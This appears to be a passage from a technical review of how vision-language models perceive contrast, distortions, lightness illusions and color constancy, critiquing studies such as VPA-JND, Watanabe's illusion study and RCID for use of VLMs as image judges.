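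The human CSF is band-pass, highest at middle spatial frequencies and lower at both ends. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at around 4–6 cycles per degree, though its exact position depends on the brightness of the display and the size of the pattern. Sensitivity falls for fine patterns because the eye's optics blur them and its receptors are too far apart to sample them. It falls for very coarse patterns because many nerve cells in the visual system respond mainly to differences between neighboring areas, which are small in a slow gradient. At the peak, people with good vision can detect gratings with a contrast of about 0.2–0.5%.

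A pattern's frequency in cycles per degree depends on viewing distance. If you move twice as far from a screen, the pattern takes up half the angle and its frequency doubles. Compression marks that are visible at a desk can disappear from across the room. A VLM judge receives a file with no viewing distance, so "Is there a visible difference?" has no single correct answer unless someone specifies the distance.

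### The smallest contrast in an 8-bit file

The faintest possible stripes in an ordinary image file alternate between neighboring pixel values, such as 128 and 129. A standard display emits 21.59% and 21.95% as much light for these values as for white, which is a Michelson contrast of about 0.8%. The contrast between neighboring values is about 0.4% near white and 1.9% at a pixel value of 50.

Near mid-gray, one step is therefore about two to four times the human threshold at the peak of the CSF. People can see fainter patterns than a file can store as even stripes, which is why clear skies sometimes show bands and why laboratories measure human thresholds on displays with finer steps. Most people would struggle to tell the grays 128 and 130 apart as flat patches, but stripes are easier to see because they repeat the same small edge many times, at the spacing the eye is most sensitive to.

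Rounding to whole pixel values can also erase a faint pattern before a model receives it. Suppose a 256-pixel-square image of random noise has an RMS contrast of 0.2% around an average of exactly 128. One step up changes the light by 1.7%, so a pixel has to deviate by 0.85% to round to a different value. That is more than four standard deviations, so only one or two of the 65,536 pixels would change, and the rest of the image would be flat gray. At an RMS contrast of 0.5%, about 9% of the pixels would change. If the average lay halfway between two pixel values, even the faintest noise would round to a pattern one full step high.

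### Measuring a VLM's contrast sensitivity

Earlier researchers estimated CSFs for image encoders from their internal vectors. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues instead questioned eight open VLMs of 2 to 8 billion parameters the way an experimenter would question a person.

Each test image was random noise filtered to a narrow band of spatial frequencies, which left a cloudy texture of known fineness. The images were 256 pixels square, and the researchers counted 64 pixels as one degree of visual angle, so each image was 4 degrees across and could show patterns no finer than 32 cycles per degree. At each frequency they used 160 contrasts, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.8.

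The models then answered a yes/no question such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" There were 25 wordings, which varied the noun ("design", "motif"), the adjective ("visible", "noticeable") or the word order. With ten noise images for each combination, every model faced 40,000 questions per frequency. The researchers fitted the proportion of "yes" answers with a Weibull curve, a standard S-shaped curve in psychophysics:

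P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

Here c is the contrast, α sets where the curve rises, and β sets how steeply it rises. The threshold is the contrast at which the curve reaches 50%.

The researchers averaged each model's sensitivity over the 25 wordings and compared the result with a standard human curve using Pearson correlation and root-mean-square error (RMSE). The correlation is high if the two curves have the same shape, even if one is far lower. RMSE measures the distance between them in units of sensitivity.

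Correlations with the human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and errors from 110 to 132. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL matched the shape of the human curve best, and the 7-billion-parameter version matched it worst. LLaVA-1.5 had the smallest error but a correlation of only 0.54. The models were mostly less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones. Seven of the eight errors were between 125 and 132, which suggests that most of the models had very low sensitivity, because the error for any curve close to zero is about the height of the human curve.

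### Weaknesses of the method

The Weibull curve that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fitted has no guess rate γ, so it starts at zero even for a model that often reports patterns in blank images. Suppose a model has a true threshold of 0.10 (with β at 2) but also says "yes" to 30% of blank images. Its "yes" answers would reach 50% at a contrast of 0.07, so its measured sensitivity would be 14 instead of 10. A model that said "yes" to most blank images would have no measurable threshold, because its "yes" rate would already be above 50% at zero contrast. The test set included images with zero contrast, so the researchers had the data to correct for false alarms.

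Another problem is that the wordings differ in meaning. "Is there a noise on the image?" literally describes the stimulus, while "Is there a composition on the image?" is hardly about visibility. Answers from the InternVL2.5 models changed most between wordings, and those from LLaVA-1.5 were among the most stable. Stability is not evidence of good vision, though, since a model that always answers "yes" is perfectly stable.

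Averaging over wordings can also create a human-like curve that few of the wordings produce. In an earlier version of the study, *Contrast Sensitivity Function of Multimodal Vision-Language Models* (2025), the averaged curve for Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one, but the correlations for the 25 separate curves averaged −0.24. A few wordings with very high sensitivities can dominate an average. The averaged curve had an error of 97.6, while the separate curves' errors averaged 45.7. An average of several curves can't be further from the human curve than those curves are on average, so the researchers must have calculated the two figures differently or left some wordings out of one of them. LLaVA-1.5's error was 50 in this version and 110 in the later version, which fitted a different curve.

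The contrast steps are too coarse to measure an observer as sensitive as a person. Spacing 160 values from 0 to 0.8 gives steps of about 0.005, so the faintest pattern in the test has a contrast of 0.5%. Someone with a threshold of 0.3% would say "yes" to every pattern, and the fit could show only that the threshold is below 0.5%. Any sensitivity reading above about 200 is therefore mostly guesswork, and rounding to 8 bits adds to the uncertainty. The coarse steps don't explain the models' low scores, because a sensitivity of 20 means a threshold of 5%, ten steps up the scale. But the method could not show whether a newer model had reached the human peak.

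The comparison with people also depends on the choice of 64 pixels per degree. At that scale, the human peak corresponds to a pattern that repeats every 11 to 16 pixels. At half the distance from the same screen, it corresponds to one that repeats every 5 to 8 pixels. The model's curve, measured in pixels, stays the same, so its correlation with human vision can rise or fall with the assumed viewing distance.

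For two models, however, the CSFs did relate to how well they recognized objects. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues removed one band of frequencies at a time from photographs of objects, or added noise in that band, while keeping the total change in pixel values equal. InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B lost the most recognition accuracy at the frequencies where their CSFs peaked. Both models' CSFs have a clear peak, so the result may not extend to models with flat or irregular ones.

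### VPA-JND: finding the first distortion a model notices

VLM judges usually compare two versions of a photograph rather than judge faint textures on a gray field. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured how much a photograph has to change before a model reports a difference. Their dataset, VPA-JND, contains about 489,000 altered versions of 21,598 images. The types of change include contrast, brightness and saturation, each with 50 levels.

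For contrast, the researchers scaled each pixel value to a number x between 0 and 1 and passed it through an S-shaped curve:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − 0.5)))

The value of k falls from 5 at level 1 to 0.5 at level 50, where the image is almost uniform gray. No level leaves the photograph unchanged. Level 1 already turns black into a dark gray (19 on the 0–255 scale), lowers white to 236, and raises midtone contrast by 25%. If the levels are evenly spaced, midtone contrast returns to its original value at about level 12 and then falls below it, so a higher level isn't always a larger change.

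In a pilot experiment on four image encoders, Chen and colleagues compared each encoder's vector for the original photograph with its vectors for the altered versions. Level 10 was slightly more similar to the original than level 5, and in the largest encoder level 20 was almost as similar as level 5. People began to see a difference at about level 5.83, so the researchers concluded that encoders have blind areas for this kind of change. A simpler explanation may be that the encoders were tracking midtone contrast fairly well. According to the formula, midtone contrast is about 16% too high at level 5, 4% too high at level 10 and 19% too low at level 20.

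The main procedure compares the original with each altered version in turn, starting at level 1, and asks whether there is a noticeable difference. A "yes" counts only if the model's written explanation agrees with it, which a separate language model checks. The next two levels must also produce a valid "yes", so that one stray answer doesn't set the threshold. The first level to pass is the first JND. That version then becomes the new reference, and the procedure repeats to find the second JND. Averaged over all the photographs, the first JNDs were:

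| Change | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 | 29.42 |
| Brightness | 8.91 | 20.26 | 19.66 | 32.56 |
| Saturation | 4.18 | 9.69 | 8.93 | 25.46 |
| Blur | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 2.87 |
| JPEG compression (100 levels) | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 | 97.19 |

If the levels are evenly spaced, people noticed a loss of brightness when the photograph's lightness values had dropped by about 15%, and GPT-4o at about 35%. People noticed an increase in saturation at about 26%, and GPT-4o at about 71%. The near-tie on blur is less impressive than it looks, because level 1 has a blur radius of 1 and nearly every photograph failed at that level. On JPEG compression, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash noticed the change before people did.

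### Why the human and model figures are not comparable

The 12 human participants and the models did different tasks. Participants watched a screen switch back and forth between the original and the altered version, and found the lowest level that produced a flicker. The models received two separate images and answered a question in words. People are very good at detecting sudden change, so a slight dimming that nobody would notice between two separate pictures can be obvious when one replaces the other in the same place. The gap between 3.42 and 14.96 for contrast therefore reflects differences in both perception and task.

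Some of the human thresholds are strangely high, given that flicker should make them very low. A 15% cut in pixel values reduces the light from a mid-gray by almost 30%, many times the 1–2% usually given for the smallest detectable change under Weber's law. The participants may have set the level at which the flicker was obvious, not the faintest flicker they could detect. Their contrast threshold also differed between the pilot (5.83) and the main study (3.42). The true gap between people and GPT-4o could therefore be larger or smaller than the one in the table.

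The procedure doesn't measure false alarms, so a model inclined to say "yes" will appear more sensitive. In a second pilot, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a contrast difference in 75% of the pairs from the lowest range of levels, while the 7-billion-parameter version reported none. In the main study, the larger model appeared more sensitive, with a first JND of 25.72 compared with 36.39 for the smaller one. Some small models appeared less sensitive because more than 80% of their replies were incomplete or otherwise invalid, which raised their thresholds. Naming the type of distortion in the question lowered the thresholds of all four models tested this way, by an average of 38% for blur.

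Compression below a model's reported JND can still change its answers. Chen and colleagues compressed the images in a general question-answering benchmark to just below each model's JPEG threshold. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same answers as before, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed an average of 16% of its answers in 12 of the 14 categories. Its threshold was 98 out of 100, which is extreme compression.

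### Measurements on later models

The strongest models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so their thresholds are now mainly of historical interest. Newer measurements use other methods, some of which avoid the yes/no problem.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, made four VLMs choose which of two patches of filtered noise, side by side in one image, had the higher contrast. The patches' RMS contrasts averaged 0.28, and the difference between them varied from trial to trial. Each trial used fresh noise, because a VLM run without random sampling gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. The researchers also swapped the answer letters between the left and right patches on half the trials, so that a preference for a letter couldn't be mistaken for a preference for a side.

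The slopes of the fitted curves give each model's JND, here the step in contrast from the model's 50/50 point to the point where it chooses the right-hand patch 75% of the time:

| Model | JND | JND as a share of 0.28 | Extra contrast the right patch needs for a 50/50 choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.044 | 16% | 0.019 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.050 | 18% | 0.010 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.019 | 7% | −0.043 |
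| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.009 | 3% | 0.014 |

People need a change of very roughly 10–20% for strong patterns, so the two newer models are probably more sensitive than people on this task. However, the researchers tested no human observers. Patches at this contrast are also easy to see, so the result doesn't show whether the models can detect a faint pattern. Noise patches are also simpler than the photographs that Mehmood and colleagues used.

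Gemma 4 also has a strong bias toward the right-hand patch, more than twice its JND. The fitted curve predicts that Gemma 4 will pick the right-hand patch about two thirds of the time when the left patch's contrast is higher by 0.03, and nearly every time when the right-hand patch's contrast is higher by the same amount. Someone who always put the edited image on the right would therefore sometimes conclude that an edit raised contrast when it had lowered it. Asking in both orders reveals the problem, because the model picks the right-hand patch both times.

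Kumaran and colleagues then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to keep or withdraw each answer, and told it to withdraw any with less than a 60% chance of being correct. It withdrew 88% of its answers, although 91% of those were right. The answers it kept were 99.95% correct, so its choices did separate the strongest evidence from the rest, but its cutoff was too strict. In a yes/no task, an equally strict cutoff would make a model appear unable to see differences that it can detect.

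Some models may react to changes that people are unlikely to notice. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to choose at random among four identical roses, except that one had a 1% blur at its edges. People wouldn't notice this blur without deliberate comparison. Claude 4.6 chose the blurred rose 44 times out of 50 in English and 50 out of 50 in Chinese. All seven models chose unevenly, but this alone doesn't prove that any of them detected the blur, because the blurred rose was always third and models often favor certain positions when asked to choose at random. Two of the models preferred the second rose. Repeating the test with four sharp roses would provide a baseline.

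Describing a distortion is harder than reacting to it. *DistortBench* (2026) tested 18 VLMs on identifying the type and severity of a distortion. GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%, and a version of the open model Qwen3.5 with only 4 billion parameters scored 56.1%. Qwen2-VL-7B, which is three generations older, scored 36.7%. The improvement since then is clear, but a judge may still misidentify a distortion it notices.

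Models can also detect a difference but misreport its location. *OddGridBench* (2026) tested whether 19 models could find the one item in a grid that differed from the others. Accuracy rose gradually as the difference grew from imperceptible to clear, much like a human psychometric function. Qwen3-VL-4B found the exact cell 52% of the time on plain grids and 70% on labeled ones. Some of its errors on plain grids were therefore mistakes in stating the position, which a threshold study would wrongly count as failures to see the difference.

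### Differences well above threshold

Many judging tasks require estimating how large a plainly visible difference looks. Yang and Chen (2026), in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up*, adapted a classic method for this, magnitude estimation. GPT-5.5 saw a gray square and gave it a number of its own choosing, then saw a second square and gave it a number in proportion to the first. After 48 such pairs, the researchers fitted a power law, in which the response is proportional to the stimulus raised to an exponent. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the stimulus doubles the number. For these squares the exponent was about 0.88.

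Yang and Chen call this variable luminance, but they set the squares by L*, the lightness scale of CIELAB. Luminance rises very roughly with the square of L*, so a model that reported physical light would have an exponent of about 2. GPT-5.5's numbers were much closer to perceived lightness. They were equally close to the stored pixel values, because L* and the pixel value are nearly proportional for grays. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 has a human-like sense of lightness or reads the numbers in the file. Squares on different backgrounds would distinguish these explanations, since a background changes how light a square looks to people without changing its pixel values.

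For image compression, where the differences are often visible, *VLIC* (2025) reports that VLMs judge visual similarity well without special training, and uses their judgments to train a compression system. People notice damage to faces and text much more than damage to grass or fur, so a judge that recognizes objects may have an advantage over a formula that treats all pixels alike. A VLM that is useful for compression can still be unreliable at telling whether a difference is visible at all.

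### Building human limits into the image

*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested whether describing a person's eyesight in the prompt makes a VLM recognize objects as that person would. The description had no effect on recognition in any of the 14 models tested. Four people with normal sight named objects in photographs at eight levels of blur. The models named the objects from either the blurred photograph or the sharp one with a description of a viewer whose eyesight would blur it to that degree. The blurred photographs reduced accuracy in seven of the models by about as much as in people. At one strong level of blur, Gemini 3.8 Flash named 61% of the objects and people named 59%. With the sharp photograph and the description, the model still named 98–99%.

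Chen also built a filter from the human CSF, using published data on 56 people with low vision. For each reader, the filter estimated the threshold contrast at every size of detail, removed whatever fell below it and added noise at the threshold. The models then read filtered sentences at a range of print sizes. For five of the seven models, the average smallest readable print was within about one eye-chart line of the readers' average. The filter predicted individual readers' smallest readable print less accurately than a simple rule based on their letter-chart scores. The filter can't represent damage that the two measurements miss, such as the loss of central vision in macular disease, which makes sentences harder to read than single letters.

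Someone could filter both images in a similar way before asking the judge to compare them, to get a verdict for a typical viewer at a given distance. This would remove details the viewer wouldn't see, but it can't help with differences that the viewer would see and the model would miss.

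## Lightness and color that depend on surroundings

Tests such as VPA-JND measure whether a model detects a difference in pixel values. People also see differences between spots with identical pixel values, because the perceived lightness and color of a spot depend on its surroundings. In Adelson's checker-shadow picture, for example, the ΔE00 between checks A and B is zero, although B looks much lighter.

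### How surroundings change lightness

The simplest case is simultaneous contrast. A mid-gray patch on a black background looks lighter than the same gray on a white background.

White's effect seems to be the opposite of contrast. Short gray bars replace parts of the stripes in a black-and-white grating. A bar that replaces part of a black stripe has white along both of its long sides, so contrast should make it look darker, but people see it as lighter than an identical bar in a white stripe. *An exponential filter model predicts lightness illusions* classes this as assimilation, a shift toward the surroundings. *Dynamic decorrelation as a unifying principle* attributes most of the effect to contrast at the bar's short ends, which touch black.

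Many vision scientists see such illusions as by-products of lightness constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same shade of gray under different lights. The light that reaches the eye from a matte surface is its reflectance (the share of light it reflects) multiplied by the light falling on it. Suppose the light checks in Adelson's picture reflect 80% of the light, the dark ones reflect 40%, and the shadow halves the light:

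| Check | Reflectance | Light falling on it | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light check outside the shadow | 80% | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| A, a dark check outside the shadow | 40% | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| B, a light check in the shadow | 80% | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Dark check in the shadow | 40% | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The eye receives only the luminance in the last column. Many combinations of reflectance and light give the same luminance, so the visual system has to use other parts of the scene to work out the shade of gray.

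### Three explanations

In the nineteenth century, Ewald Hering explained lightness by local contrast. Nerve cells in the eye respond to the difference between a spot and its neighbors, which would make B look lighter than A, because B is brighter than the dark checks around it (0.40 against 0.20) and A is darker than its light neighbors (0.40 against 0.80). Maertens et al. (2015) point out that the two checks differ both in their immediate surroundings and in whether they lie in the shadow, so the picture alone can't separate the two causes. Local contrast can't be the whole explanation, because Soranzo and Gilchrist (2019), in *Layer and framework theories of lightness*, describe experiments in which a change in apparent depth made a surface go from looking nearly black to nearly white, with no change in the image on the retina.

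Hering's rival Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the visual system unconsciously estimates the light falling on a surface and discounts it. Dividing B's luminance by the light in the shadow gives 0.40 / 0.5, or 80%, while dividing A's luminance by the light falling on A gives 40%. This explains why B looks light, but it predicts perfect constancy, which people don't have. In the early twentieth century, David Katz asked people to adjust a gray disk in bright light until it matched a disk in shadow. Their settings were closer to equal reflectance than to equal luminance, but the disk in shadow still looked somewhat too dark. People can also have good color constancy but estimate the light poorly, according to *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026). This is some evidence against Helmholtz's proposal, though people might not be able to report an unconscious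 estimate.

Gilchrist's anchoring theory needs no estimate of the light. It assumes that the visual system groups surfaces that seem to share the same lighting and treats the one with the highest luminance as white:

perceived reflectance = (target luminance / highest luminance) × 90%

*A cortical edge-integration model of object-based lightness computation* describes Adhémar Gelb's demonstration of the rule. A charcoal paper alone in a spotlight looks white. When someone adds a gray paper to the spotlight, the gray paper looks white and the charcoal one looks darker.

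In the checker-shadow example, A's value is 0.40 / 0.80 × 90%, or 45%. B has the highest luminance within the shadow, so its local value is 90%, but its value relative to the whole picture is also 45%. The theory averages B's two values, with weights that depend mainly on how many surfaces the local region contains. If the local value has two thirds of the weight, B's predicted value is 75%, much lighter than A but darker than white. The theory therefore predicts both constancy and its failures. Applying the formula to a photograph requires knowing which surfaces share the same light, and an image file doesn't record that.

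Surroundings affect apparent contrast too. Soranzo and Gilchrist cite an experiment in which people saw an array of grays with a luminance range of 5:1 as spanning almost 30:1, roughly the full range from black to white paper. Another array with a range of 2,500:1 also appeared to span about 30:1. So a picture's measured luminance range can fail to predict how flat it looks.

Human answers also change with viewing time. In *Lightness in a Flash*, Kaneko and Gilchrist (2020) found that simultaneous contrast was much stronger when people saw the display for only 15 milliseconds. At that duration, a second illusion reversed and a third disappeared.

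### Claude on 25 illusions

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, asked recent models both physical and appearance questions about the same pictures. Famous illusions appear in training data along with their explanations, so Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 classical illusions, eight of them about lightness or color. Each illusion had a normal, a reversed and a control version. The reversed version swapped the inducing elements (the parts of a picture that cause an illusion), which in a two-patch figure makes the other patch look lighter. The control version left out those elements, so identical patches also looked identical. In 11 of the illusions, half of the control images had a real 10% difference, to test whether the model could detect one.

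Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered eight versions of the question about each image, each with thinking turned off and on. For two gray patches, the plain version amounts to "Which patch looks lighter?" Another version asked which patch is actually lighter. The other six still asked how the picture looks, but first added something:

- a false statement that the patch opposite the illusion is slightly lighter
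- a warning not to be fooled by appearances
- the fact that the figure is an illusion
- the kind of illusion
- the name of the illusion
- the truth that the patches are identical

With three paraphrases of each version and 16 repeats, the study collected 460,800 answers.

When asked for the physical fact, the models rarely gave the illusion answer. Haiku gave it in 13% of cases without thinking and 3% with thinking, and Sonnet in 0.4% and 0.6%. When asked how the picture looks, the models often gave the illusion answer, even if they had been told about the illusion. After a prompt that stated the truth, they still gave it in 71% to 89% of cases across the four settings. Among the prompts about appearance, only the one that warned the model not to be fooled reduced the rate of illusion answers.

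A model could reach a high rate by always answering "left". Watanabe therefore took only the answers that named a side and calculated how many named the side the illusion favors, over normal and reversed images together. A fixed preference for one side gives 50%. For the four lightness and color figures with two patches to compare, the percentages were as follows, with the plain question first and the question that stated the truth second:

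| Illusion | Haiku, no thinking | Haiku, thinking | Sonnet, no thinking | Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous contrast | 94 / 79 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Checker shadow | 48 / 53 | 93 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| White's effect | 79 / 42 | 55 / 65 | 53 / 59 | 83 / 88 |
| Color contrast | 0 / 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Sonnet's answers followed simultaneous contrast, color contrast and the checker shadow almost without exception. White's effect was much weaker in most settings, possibly because it conflicts with the simple rule that a patch looks lighter on a dark background, which is enough to predict simultaneous contrast. Haiku without thinking chose the wrong side for color contrast nearly every time, so it must have been responding to something in the picture, perhaps the color of the background.

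The other four lightness and color figures had yes/no questions. Here the measure is the share of illusion answers on the illusion images minus the share on the controls, in percentage points:

| Illusion | Haiku, no thinking | Haiku, thinking | Sonnet, no thinking | Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munker-White (colored stripes change the apparent hue of patches) | 0 / 38 | 13 / 73 | 72 / 99 | 79 / 100 |
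| Hermann grid (gray spots at the crossings) | 28 / 73 | 78 / 21 | 82 / 56 | 53 / 70 |
| Neon color spreading (color seems to leak from lines) | 33 / 15 | 2 / 18 | 46 / 0 | 14 / 13 |
| Scintillating grid (dots seem to flash at the crossings) | 7 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 1 / −3 | 0 / −28 |

The models hardly ever reported the scintillating grid illusion, which people see mainly in their peripheral vision. On the Munker-White figure, the models in all four settings reported the illusion more often after a prompt that stated the truth about the figure. Watanabe notes that the prompt's wording ("Even so, which looks ...?") invites an answer other than "same".

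### What the illusion answers could mean

The control images showed that some answers came from recognizing a figure. The models said that controls resembling the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings seemed to move, although these images lacked the features that cause the motion. They also reported a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure that doesn't produce one. This problem was smaller for all eight lightness and color figures. On the plain question, the models gave the illusion answer on at most 19% of the yes/no controls and correctly answered "same" on 86% to 100% of the two-patch controls.

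The reversed images show that Sonnet's answers depend on the surroundings, but not how. The patch's internal representation may shift with its background, as it seems to in people. Alternatively, the model may detect which background is darker and apply a rule learned from text about how such figures look. Watanabe says the data can't distinguish these explanations. A matching experiment would help. It would darken one patch in small steps until the model chooses each patch half the time, then compare that point with people's. This would also measure the size of the illusion, which matters because a model that always names the right patch may still greatly exaggerate a slight effect.

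The study tested no people, so the expected answers come from the literature, and some of the new drawings may work less well on people. Both models come from one developer. The low rate of illusion answers to the physical question may also not mean that the models compared the patches. The two patches were identical in every illusion image, and the real 10% differences appeared only in controls without the inducing elements, so a model could avoid the illusion answer by recognizing an illusion figure and saying "same".

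### Perceiving or recalling

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on the missing combination. Their image generator, VI-Probe, covers 27 illusions, seven of them about color or lightness. In the classic version, the answer to a question such as "Are the two small squares of the same color?" is usually yes. An altered version introduces a real difference, so the answer flips, and a matched pair of controls has no inducing elements. The researchers asked each question in both directions ("same?" and "different?") and counted an image as correct only if both answers were right. Over all 27 illusions, the accuracy was:

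| Model (accuracy, %) | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2 | 17.8 | 91.7 | 23.8 |

GPT-5's scores were close to those of a model that always answered "same", which would get 100% on the classic illusions and 0% on the altered ones. But its score on the altered controls shows that GPT-5 could often detect a real difference when nothing in the picture suggested an illusion. Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 relied on memory, which seems sound. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, however, did almost as badly on the altered controls as on the altered illusions, which suggests that it missed the differences or tended to answer "same" for every picture.

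The strength setting in VI-Probe is also hard to interpret. GPT-5's accuracy on the altered controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alteration grew stronger, even though a larger real difference should be easier to see.

Color illusions misled three of the four model families less than length illusions did. Anthropic's models scored about 2 percentage points lower on altered color illusions than on their controls, compared with 26 points lower for length. The color gap was about 10 points for Qwen's models and 12 for Google's. These models are more than a year old, but the small gap for Claude fits Watanabe's finding that recognition played little part in its answers to lightness and color figures.

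Telling a model to ignore prior knowledge may only change its response bias. When Sun and colleagues tried this on the size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2% to 66% on the altered images but fell from 98% to 14% on the classic ones. The average of the two dropped from 50% to 40%, so the instruction made GPT-5 answer "different" more often without making it better at distinguishing the two kinds of image.

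### Pixel values or human perception

Classic illusion figures are rare in the images that people want judged. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, built RCID, a dataset of 19,000 realistic pictures, half of which are controls without an illusion. In 8,000 of the pictures, similar patches have backgrounds of different brightness, as in simultaneous contrast. Another 9,000 use dark stripes, and the remaining 2,000 are photographs under a colored filter. The filter can leave a player's uniform with no red pixels, but people still see it as red because they discount the filter.

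Each image received answers from five of the 241 participants and counted as an illusion if it fooled at least three of them. Only 21.6% of these images fooled all five. The "human answer" is therefore the majority's answer, and a judge that disagrees with it may still agree with one or two of the five people.

Each question came in two forms, one asking for a comparison "based on pixel values" and the other "based on human perception". Mao and colleagues first trained several open models to compare colors in pictures without illusions, so that poor color comparison wouldn't pass for an illusion. Changing between the two forms then made little difference. For LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, they also trained a version on illusion images, with the pixel answer for one form of the question and the human answer for the other:

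| Illusion | Question | Original model: pixel / human answer (%) | After training: pixel / human answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Pixel values | 35.4 / 41.2 | 83.9 / 6.9 |
| Contrast | Human perception | 32.4 / 37.4 | 8.1 / 79.0 |
| Filter | Pixel values | 20.0 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 24.3 |
| Filter | Human perception | 19.8 / 64.6 | 12.1 / 82.3 |
| Stripes | Pixel values | 30.3 / 35.2 | 84.5 / 9.8 |
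| Stripes | Human perception | 28.3 / 40.1 | 15.4 / 76.7 |

The remaining answers matched neither. One model can thus learn to give both kinds of answer and choose between them based on the wording. In Watanabe's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed its answers with the wording without any such training, so the best current models are probably not as insensitive to wording as these older ones.

Part of the effect may arise before language is involved. Mao and colleagues trained image-only models to judge which of two rectangles was darker. The models got more than 95% right on ordinary pictures but did worse on illusions. The filter images fooled both people and LLaVA more often when they showed complex scenes than when they showed a single object. This fits the idea of discounting the illumination, since a scene with many objects gives more evidence about the filter.

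### Constancy across lighting

In the patch illusions, surroundings make equal patches look different. Constancy instead requires ignoring a real difference in the pixels because the surface is the same. This matters when a judge checks whether a product in a relit photograph has kept its color.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 models on constancy of color, shape and size, mostly with photographs and videos. Average accuracy was 59% for color, 72% for shape and 58% for size. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 10 percentage points higher on color on average, but parameter count explained only about 10% of the variation between models. The main results include no human baseline, so they can't show how far the models fall short of people. A model can also answer some questions correctly by knowing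 that walls are usually white, without taking the lighting into account.

The relative reflectance task in the BLINK benchmark tests the same ability more directly. Models must judge which of two marked points in an image is on the darker surface, or whether the two surfaces are about the same. *The Cost of Language* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 32.1%, no better than guessing among the three answers.

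Much stronger models have since come close to people on a related task. Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026), in *APPCON-BENCH*, studied material rather than color. They used computer graphics to render objects that varied in gloss and in how metallic they were, and then changed either the object's shape or the lighting. The benchmark has 3,000 trials, and 420 people and 12 open VLMs took part. In the basic task, the observer sees a reference object and picks which of two others has the same material. The best model was Qwen3.8-27B:

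| What differed from the reference | People | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Shape | 83.1% | 74.1% |
| Average | 80.2% | 77.0% |

The model did slightly better than people when the lighting changed and clearly worse when the shape changed. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues suggest that the artificial shapes, such as spheres with ridges and bumps, may partly explain the worse result. The lighting result is encouraging for checks on relit photographs, but gloss differs from color as a test of constancy because highlights provide a lot of information about the lighting. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model would judge a paint color to be the same under different lighting.

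When asked instead whether two objects had the same material, Qwen3.8-27B leaned toward "same". It gave that answer for 39.5% of the pairs that differed in material and in which it had reported a difference in both gloss and metallic look, compared with 14% for people. People weren't perfectly constant either, reporting a difference in gloss 63% of the time when only the lighting changed.

*Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) tested whether 19 open VLMs and several leading commercial ones could judge if the shadows in photographs were physically consistent with the scene. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than chance, and only slightly. People can have good color constancy without estimating the light well, and a VLM that judges shadows poorly might too, so constancy has to be tested separately.

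### Wording the criterion

Researchers who study constancy in people have long had to choose between asking how a surface looks and asking what it is made of. *Color constancy in real-world settings* describes older experiments on small screens in which people adjusted a patch under one light to match a patch under another. They scored 13–50% on a scale where 0% means matching the light and 100% means matching the surface. They scored higher when told to make the patches look as if they came from the same paper than when told to make them appear the same. *Human color constancy in cast shadows* cites a similar result. In *Color and gloss constancy under diverse lighting environments*, the researchers told participants to adjust an object until it seemed made of the same material as another, to measure how well people infer surface properties.

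The criterion for a VLM judge needs the same choice. "Has the sofa kept its color?" has at least three reasonable meanings if an edit has changed the lighting from daylight to a warm lamp:

| Meaning | Possible wording | Likely answer for the relit sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | "Do the pixels of the sofa have the same color values in both images?" | No |
| Appearance | "Would the sofa look the same color to a person viewing the two images side by side?" | No, it looks warmer |
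| Surface | "Ignoring the lighting, is the sofa upholstered in the same color of fabric?" | Yes |

The physical answer for the checks in Adelson's picture is that they are the same, but B is lighter under the other two meanings. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) asks the surface question in technical terms, as the albedo (another word for reflectance) "without the effect of shading".

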